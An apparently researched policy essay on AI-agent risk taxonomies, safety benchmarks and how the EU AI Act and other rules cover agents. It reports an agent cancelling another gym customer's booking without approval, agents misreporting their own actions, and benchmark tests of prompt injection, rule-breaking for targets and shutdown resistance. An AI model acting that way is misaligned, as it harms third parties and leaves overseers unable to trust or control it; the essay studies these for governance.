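| Eticas | Agentic AI: autonomous actions and tool use | An auditor needs to test actions as well as answers | Who suffered, and how |
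| JANUS | Agent-originated | The agent handled an ordinary request badly | The gym's faulty software and the unfairness of the request |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Level 4 or 5 | How much control Andrew had given up | Whether anything went wrong |
| MIT causal scheme | AI, intentional, after deployment | The removal served the agent's goal | Andrew's part, and any doubt about what the agent expected |

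None of these labels is wrong, but only the Berkeley domains come close to describing a type of harm. The others describe a kind of system, an origin, a level of control or a cause. An incident database could record several of them for the same incident.

### The trouble with "intentional"

"Intentional" is the least certain entry in the table. Mitchell and colleagues note that philosophers usually explain intentional action through an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and that AI systems aren't known to have such mental states. The MIT scheme avoids this problem by counting an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, but it doesn't specify whose goal or whose expectation matters.

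The classification may differ for each part of the incident. The agent was trying to book classes months ahead, so "AI, intentional" fits that part well. Removing the other customer was a means to Andrew's goal, which also suggests "intentional", but the agent described it as a test that "actually" worked, so it may not have expected to succeed. If Andrew understood that someone else would have to lose a place, "human, intentional" is also defensible. Neither he nor the agent seems to have expected the removal to be permanent, which makes its permanence "unintentional".

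An agent's own explanation can't establish intent, because agents often misreport what they did. A log would help investigators determine what the user asked for, whether anyone approved the action, and whether the agent had information showing that the action would affect another person. Investigators would be more likely to agree on these answers than on whether software intended something.

The choice can also affect statistics. If one team coded every harmful shortcut an agent took as intentional and another coded them as accidents, they could report opposite trends from the same incidents.

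### Can anyone fix an agent's scope in advance?

The Berkeley Profile has drawn criticism for its controls more than for its categories. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls it the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks but argues that its controls suit systems that take separate, reviewable steps.

The Profile recommends human review when, for example, an agent has run unsupervised for a certain time or made a certain number of requests to other software. One objection is that the agent may already have made the important decisions by then. The gym case supports this objection, since a single cancellation could do the damage long before the agent reached any such limit. The objection to shutdown is that stopping one agent doesn't stop others to which it has already delegated work.

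The broadest objection is that the Profile relies on permissions that people set in advance, even though it acknowledges that an agent's scope can grow or shrink as it works. The Stanford post instead recommends 48 controls that its author compiled, including human approval before sensitive actions, lists of permitted actions, and a trial run that blocks the agent if its plan doesn't match what people have approved.

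Berkeley's Profile already includes some controls that apply before an agent acts, so the charge that its controls work only after the event is too strong. PPC Land reports that the Profile calls for checks on an agent's plans before execution and human approval of external communications. It also recommends treating agents as untrusted when people can't see their reasoning well enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, credits the Profile with examining how an agent reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

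The rival controls also have the problem of scope, because somebody has to write the list of permitted actions beforehand. Their main advantage is that they check each action before it happens, but what the list describes matters just as much. "The assistant may use the gym's booking system" would have allowed the removal, while "the assistant may change only Andrew's bookings" would have forbidden it. For a small task like this, people can set a useful limit in advance by specifying whose affairs the agent may change as well as which tools it may use. This is much harder for an agent that has to negotiate with strangers or delegate to other agents.

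Ruan (2026) instead argues in *Governance by Design* that frameworks such as Berkeley's are broadly adequate for agents that a company designs and coordinates, but not for agents that meet across the internet with nobody in charge. His main example is the network around OpenClaw, which includes Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents. About 12% of them were active during one study. Ruan wants new institutions to coordinate such agents and settle their disputes.

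The gym case supports part of this argument. Andrew was using OpenClaw at home and had no risk department to read a 67-page standard. But only one agent was involved, so institutions for societies of agents probably wouldn't have helped, though a check in the booking software would have.

### What forty benchmarks measure

Risk categories also influence which dangers researchers test for. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 into ten risk categories and compares how each benchmark tests agents.

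They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench, the closest of the four to the gym case, tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. The table shows the rates of unsafe behaviour for five of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
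|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured the overall agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

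$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S measures how far the models' total ranks spread around their average. The formula needs a small correction for ties. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 1/m when they are random, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement beyond chance.

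This is a good reason not to call a model "safe" after one test, but the result is less decisive than it looks. Ten of those 11 models scored 0% on InjecAgent, so the benchmark hardly separates them. Eight scored between 4% and 12% on AgentHarm, but 50 tasks are too few to rank them reliably. The 100% failure rates on AgentDojo also call for caution. Li and colleagues attribute them to capable models following every instruction, including an attacker's, but Xiong and colleagues used a different set-up on the same benchmark and measured a rate of only 16.6% for an agent without a guard.

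Tests of different risks can also be expected to disagree somewhat, because a model can refuse a criminal's request and still obey an instruction hidden in an email. It is more troubling that AgentDojo and InjecAgent gave such different results for the same three models, since both test prompt injection. Tests in the same risk category may therefore measure different things.

The benchmarks leave large gaps. None focuses on robustness, such as whether an agent behaves safely when someone rewords the same request. Only six of the 40 test for dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown, and just one uses live systems. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it compresses its working memory, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's inbox. They also don't systematically measure how safety changes over long use, so they reveal little about persistence.

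Discrimination isn't among the ten categories. Li and colleagues excluded bias tests designed for chatbots, which is reasonable in a study of agents. But a company that used the ten categories as its checklist could test an agent thoroughly without finding out whether it treats women and men equally. *AgentFairBench* shows that researchers can build a test for this.

### The cost of a new category

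A new category can make comparisons with old data misleading. Suppose a database lists 100 security incidents in one year and 120 in the next, 40 of which involve agents. If its editors move those 40 to a new agent category, security incidents appear to fall by 20% when they rose by 20%. The editors could recode the earlier years, but old reports may not specify whether the system was an agent.

Old and new risk categories are hard to match. Eticas found no match in the MIT repository for any risk in its Agentic AI category, although both taxonomies have a heading for multi-agent risks. The comparison may therefore have missed risks that the repository does cover. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe their mappings as tentative and revise them by hand.

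Eticas has sensible ways to limit the problems caused by changes to its categories. It later broadened and renamed the privacy risk in its GPT-4 example, but the old identifier still leads to the new entry, and the test result records which version of the taxonomy the test used. Other databases could adopt both practices.

Leaving an incident in its old category and also adding it to a new one avoids the false fall but can lead to double counting. Li and colleagues let a benchmark have more than one main risk, so the category totals for the 40 benchmarks add up to 49, which overstates the number of benchmarks by more than a fifth. The gym case could likewise appear under security, loss of control and agents, although only one customer lost a place.

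A better solution is to give each incident one entry, keep the old harm categories, and add fields for how the system worked. For the gym case, the fields would record that an agent was involved, that nobody approved the removal, that the booking software lacked a check, and that the agent couldn't undo the change. Researchers could then count the incident once and still find it in a search for agents or for security flaws. They could also compare incidents with the same type of harm but different levels of autonomy, which a single category for all agents wouldn't allow.

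## How well do rules built on these categories cover agents?

An incident database can give one event several labels, but the categories in a law determine who must do what. The main test case is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, before agents were in wide use. The Act came into force in August 2024 and also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that a framework designed for conventional AI systems can be a poor fit for agents. The size of the problem depends on which of the Act's rules apply to a particular agent.

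### Two routes into the AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties depend either on what a system is for or on how capable a model is.

A system is "high-risk" if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, border control and justice. The intended purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

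A model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must then test it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but that alone brings few duties. An AI travel agent built on a leading model may not be high-risk, although the company that made the model has to assess it for systemic risk. If an agent built on the same model marks university entrance exams, the rules for high-risk systems apply as well.

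The high-risk rules have not started to apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It moved the start for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards when the paper was last updated in October 2026. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

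### The purpose of an agent that can do almost anything

Intended purpose is a workable test for software that only marks exams. But an office agent with access to email and files can sort invoices and then rank job applicants without any change to its software. If the provider's description determined whether the high-risk rules applied, a company could avoid them by calling its agent a productivity assistant.

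The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would make this much harder. A provider that presents its system as broadly useful would have to limit it or exclude high-risk uses consistently. Otherwise those uses would count as part of the intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertisements show managers comparing job candidates. DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers mention recruitment in their marketing.

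Human approval doesn't change the classification either. A screening agent remains high-risk even if a recruiter confirms every rejection, because the European Commission looks at the system's purpose, not who makes the final decision.

The draft also calls for linked components to be assessed together, and gives agentic systems as an example. Software that only schedules interviews is normally exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but the same function loses its exemption inside an agent that also ranks applicants. Without this rule, a vendor could split a hiring agent into several narrow tools and claim an exemption for each.

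One passage in the draft is too broad if taken literally, because it denies the exemption to any component of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", which could include a harmless tool for finding duplicate files. Elsewhere the draft limits the rule to components that together serve a high-risk purpose, which makes more sense. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* (2026), but even the final version won't bind the courts.

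AI uses were difficult to classify even before agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The study predates the final text of the Act and the draft guidelines, so the share may now be lower.

### An office agent that starts screening applicants

Suppose a software firm builds an office agent on another company's leading model and sells it to a haulage company, which uses it to answer email and book meetings. When the haulage company later needs a bookkeeper, a manager tells the agent to score the 200 applications and reject the weakest. The company hasn't bought or installed anything new, but the agent is now doing something that Annex III lists as high-risk.

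The European Commission gives similar examples of high-risk hiring tools. One is a background check that flags unexplained employment gaps.

The employer's duties depend heavily on what the software firm wrote about its product. The table shows the main duties that will apply once the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

| Company | Before the screening | After, if the seller clearly excluded recruitment | After, if the seller marketed the agent for any office task |
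|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Assess and reduce systemic risks; tell the software firm about the model's abilities and limits | The same | The same |
| Software firm (seller) | Design the agent so that people know they are dealing with an AI | No high-risk duties | All the duties of a high-risk provider, including risk management, bias checks, documentation and registration |
| Haulage company (employer) | Support staff in learning to use AI | The duties of a high-risk provider and of a deployer | The duties of a deployer, including monitoring, keeping logs and telling applicants |

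In the last column, the seller's high-risk duties apply from the day it puts the agent on the market, rather than from the manager's request, because its marketing made recruitment one of the agent's intended purposes.

The employer has heavier duties in the middle column. By changing the agent's purpose, the haulage company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it wrote no code. It would then have to document and assess a system whose inner workings it has never seen. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) confirms that a company can acquire these duties by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose.

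The amended Act normally requires the original provider to help by sharing technical documentation, describing known failures and giving targeted access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that these duties don't apply if the provider "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion can therefore make the employer responsible and release the original provider from having to help.

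This arrangement is fair to a seller whose customer ignored a clear warning. But it may do little to protect the applicants, because a manager who types one sentence into an agent is unlikely to realise that this makes the company a provider. The seller could prevent the problem by having the agent refuse to score applicants, which would be more dependable than a contract clause. If the haulage company wants automated screening, it would do better to buy a recruitment product, whose provider would owe the high-risk duties.

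### Oversight and disclosure

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override their output and stop them. Deployers must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The provider has to specify oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry them out. This seems a little too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to include the oversight measures, and the Act refers to deployers "implementing" them.

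A bigger problem is that oversight may not work even when everyone complies. The haulage company's overseer can press a stop button, but that won't unsend 150 rejection emails. An overseer with training and authority may also miss most errors, as reviewers did in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch.

Disclosure rules start earlier than the high-risk rules. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't affect this duty. The Commission published guidelines on the duty in July, according to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026). An office agent that answers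 applicants' emails should therefore identify itself as an AI. Many products in the 2025 AI Agent Index had no documented default for doing so.

From December 2027, the employer will also have to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in decisions that significantly affect them. In the 16 months before that, an applicant could learn that an AI wrote her rejection email but have no right under the AI Act to know that it also scored her application. EU data protection law partly fills this gap, because it already restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and gives people a right to information about them.

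### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The rules for the most capable models rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among its 24 signatories, while Meta has refused to sign. Signatories have to look for systemic risks in general, and they must always assess four in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
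- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The Code suits agents better than the high-risk rules do. Signatories have to test how a model behaves when it has tools and is part of a larger system, not just how it answers single questions. For example, a company might give an agent weeks of customer requests and check whether it starts to pursue its goal in harmful ways. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it has to restrict the model or withhold it.

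The Code is less specific about what to do when a test goes badly. It lists possible safeguards but largely lets companies choose which are appropriate, and Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific guidance on emergency stops for agents. They also write that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act, but European Parliament Research says only harmonised standards can do this. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, so signatories may have less legal protection than they expect.

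Discrimination isn't among the four risks. Unlike the Act's systemic risks, it doesn't depend on advanced capabilities, since a weak model can mark down women's CVs as easily as a strong one. The Act therefore addresses discrimination mainly through its high-risk rules, which require providers to check their data for bias and report differences in performance between groups.

Some deployers also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public hospital that screened nurses with the office agent would have to do the assessment, but the haulage company would not. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

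A periodic assessment may also miss a bias that develops in an agent's notes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, which helps with testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the rule is written for companies that use the data briefly and then delete them, whereas an agent that adapts needs repeated tests. Testing with matched fictitious CVs avoids much of this difficulty because they contain no real applicant's data.

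The delay therefore affects the risk categories unevenly. The Commission can already enforce the rules on cyberattacks and loss of control. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Applicants whom an agent rejects because of their age must wait until December 2027 for most of the Act's protection, although other EU law already prohibits this discrimination.

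### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law like the AI Act. State laws and voluntary commitments cover some of the same risks.

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination resembles the EU's high-risk rules but depends on how a system is used. As passed, it applies to a system that makes a consequential decision about someone or is a substantial factor in one. This test suits agents better than the EU's test of intended purpose, because the office agent would be covered as soon as it scored applicants, however it was marketed. The employer would generally have to assess the system's impact, notify applicants, explain rejections and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

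In August 2025, Colorado's legislators failed to agree on a rewrite of the law and instead postponed its start from February to June 2026. Opponents kept pushing for a narrower replacement, so an employer should check which version applies before relying on the 2024 text.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks and leaves discrimination to other laws. Its main duties, publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents to the state, fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Gardhouse and colleagues think that regulating large developers, as New York's RAISE Act also does, avoids some of the problems of classifying each system. But the rules may not cover a small company with a very capable agent.

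California's law has one clear advantage for agents, because it explicitly covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an internal research model. The EU's position on such models is less clear. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but its duties for the most capable models cover risks that arise during development.

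California law treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would not have qualified on that ground, although the law has other grounds for reporting.

The newest American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

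The accord could help with incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where weak internal controls were part of the problem. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without shared standards. The commitments are also voluntary, and neither deadline would help someone whom an employer's agent rejected unfairly.

### Singapore's framework for agents

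Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, for organisations that build agents or buy them. It recommends four things:

- Assess the risks before deployment, and limit them by restricting the agent's tools, data and autonomy.
- Make people meaningfully accountable, with set points at which somebody has to approve the agent's actions.
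- Use technical controls, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards.
- Give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

The haulage company would have to consider the agent's permissions before the manager made any request. If the agent was deployed to handle email and meetings, it might not have access to the folder of applications, and the request to score them would fail. This addresses a weakness in the AI Act, which places comparatively light duties on deployers even though they often choose what an agent can access.

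Careful companies can use the framework as a checklist, but it is voluntary and has no penalties of its own, so others can ignore it.

### Are rules for fixed products enough?

Gardhouse and colleagues think the main weakness of the AI Act is that it treats AI as a product whose risks are largely settled before sale. They illustrate this with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s office it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test at Anthropic would therefore have been a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

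Several of the Act's duties fit such a system poorly. High-risk systems have to be accurate, but accuracy can't be judged without a right answer. Reasonable people will disagree, for example, about how an agent that allocates scarce housing support should balance need, efficiency and local priorities. Providers have to manage risks throughout a system's life, but only those they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A company that makes an outside tool for an agent may be neither a model provider nor a system provider, and the Act then relies mostly on contracts to make it cooperate.

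Even well-drafted rules for agents would be hard to enforce if the EU's AI Office couldn't hire people who know how to test agents. The office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI instead of regulating it. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for its senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR.

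The opposing view is that the law already covers agents because its most important duties are broad. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and the ability to adapt after deployment. Employers may not discriminate, whether they use an agent, a spreadsheet or a human manager. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue that courts can judge AI systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible without deciding what an agent intended.

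Europe is also extending its liability law through a revised directive on defective products, which expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. This could help someone whose personal files an agent destroyed.

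Britain has relied on existing law more than the EU has. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government told existing regulators to govern AI where people use it, with a light touch. This approach lets a financial regulator deal with a faulty banking agent without first deciding whether the agent belongs in a special category. But Ritchie and colleagues recommend updating the law on both discrimination and AI agents.

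Existing law is most useful when victims know they have been harmed and can trace the cause. A job applicant whom an agent rejects unfairly often doesn't know that the rejection was unfair or what caused it. Suppose biased screening costs 100 people $5,000 each, and only one brings a successful claim. The employer pays $5,000 for $500,000 of harm, and that payment may be less than the price of an audit. The new product liability rules won't change this, because they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination as such. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

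Claims for compensation and rules like those in the AI Act therefore depend on each other. A rejected applicant has a much better chance in court if the employer had to tell her about the agent and keep its logs, and the Act will require both. The delay to December 2027 postpones these duties and the evidence they would produce. Even then, the Act's minimum period for keeping a high-risk system's logs is only six months, and an agent's biased note could affect decisions for much longer.
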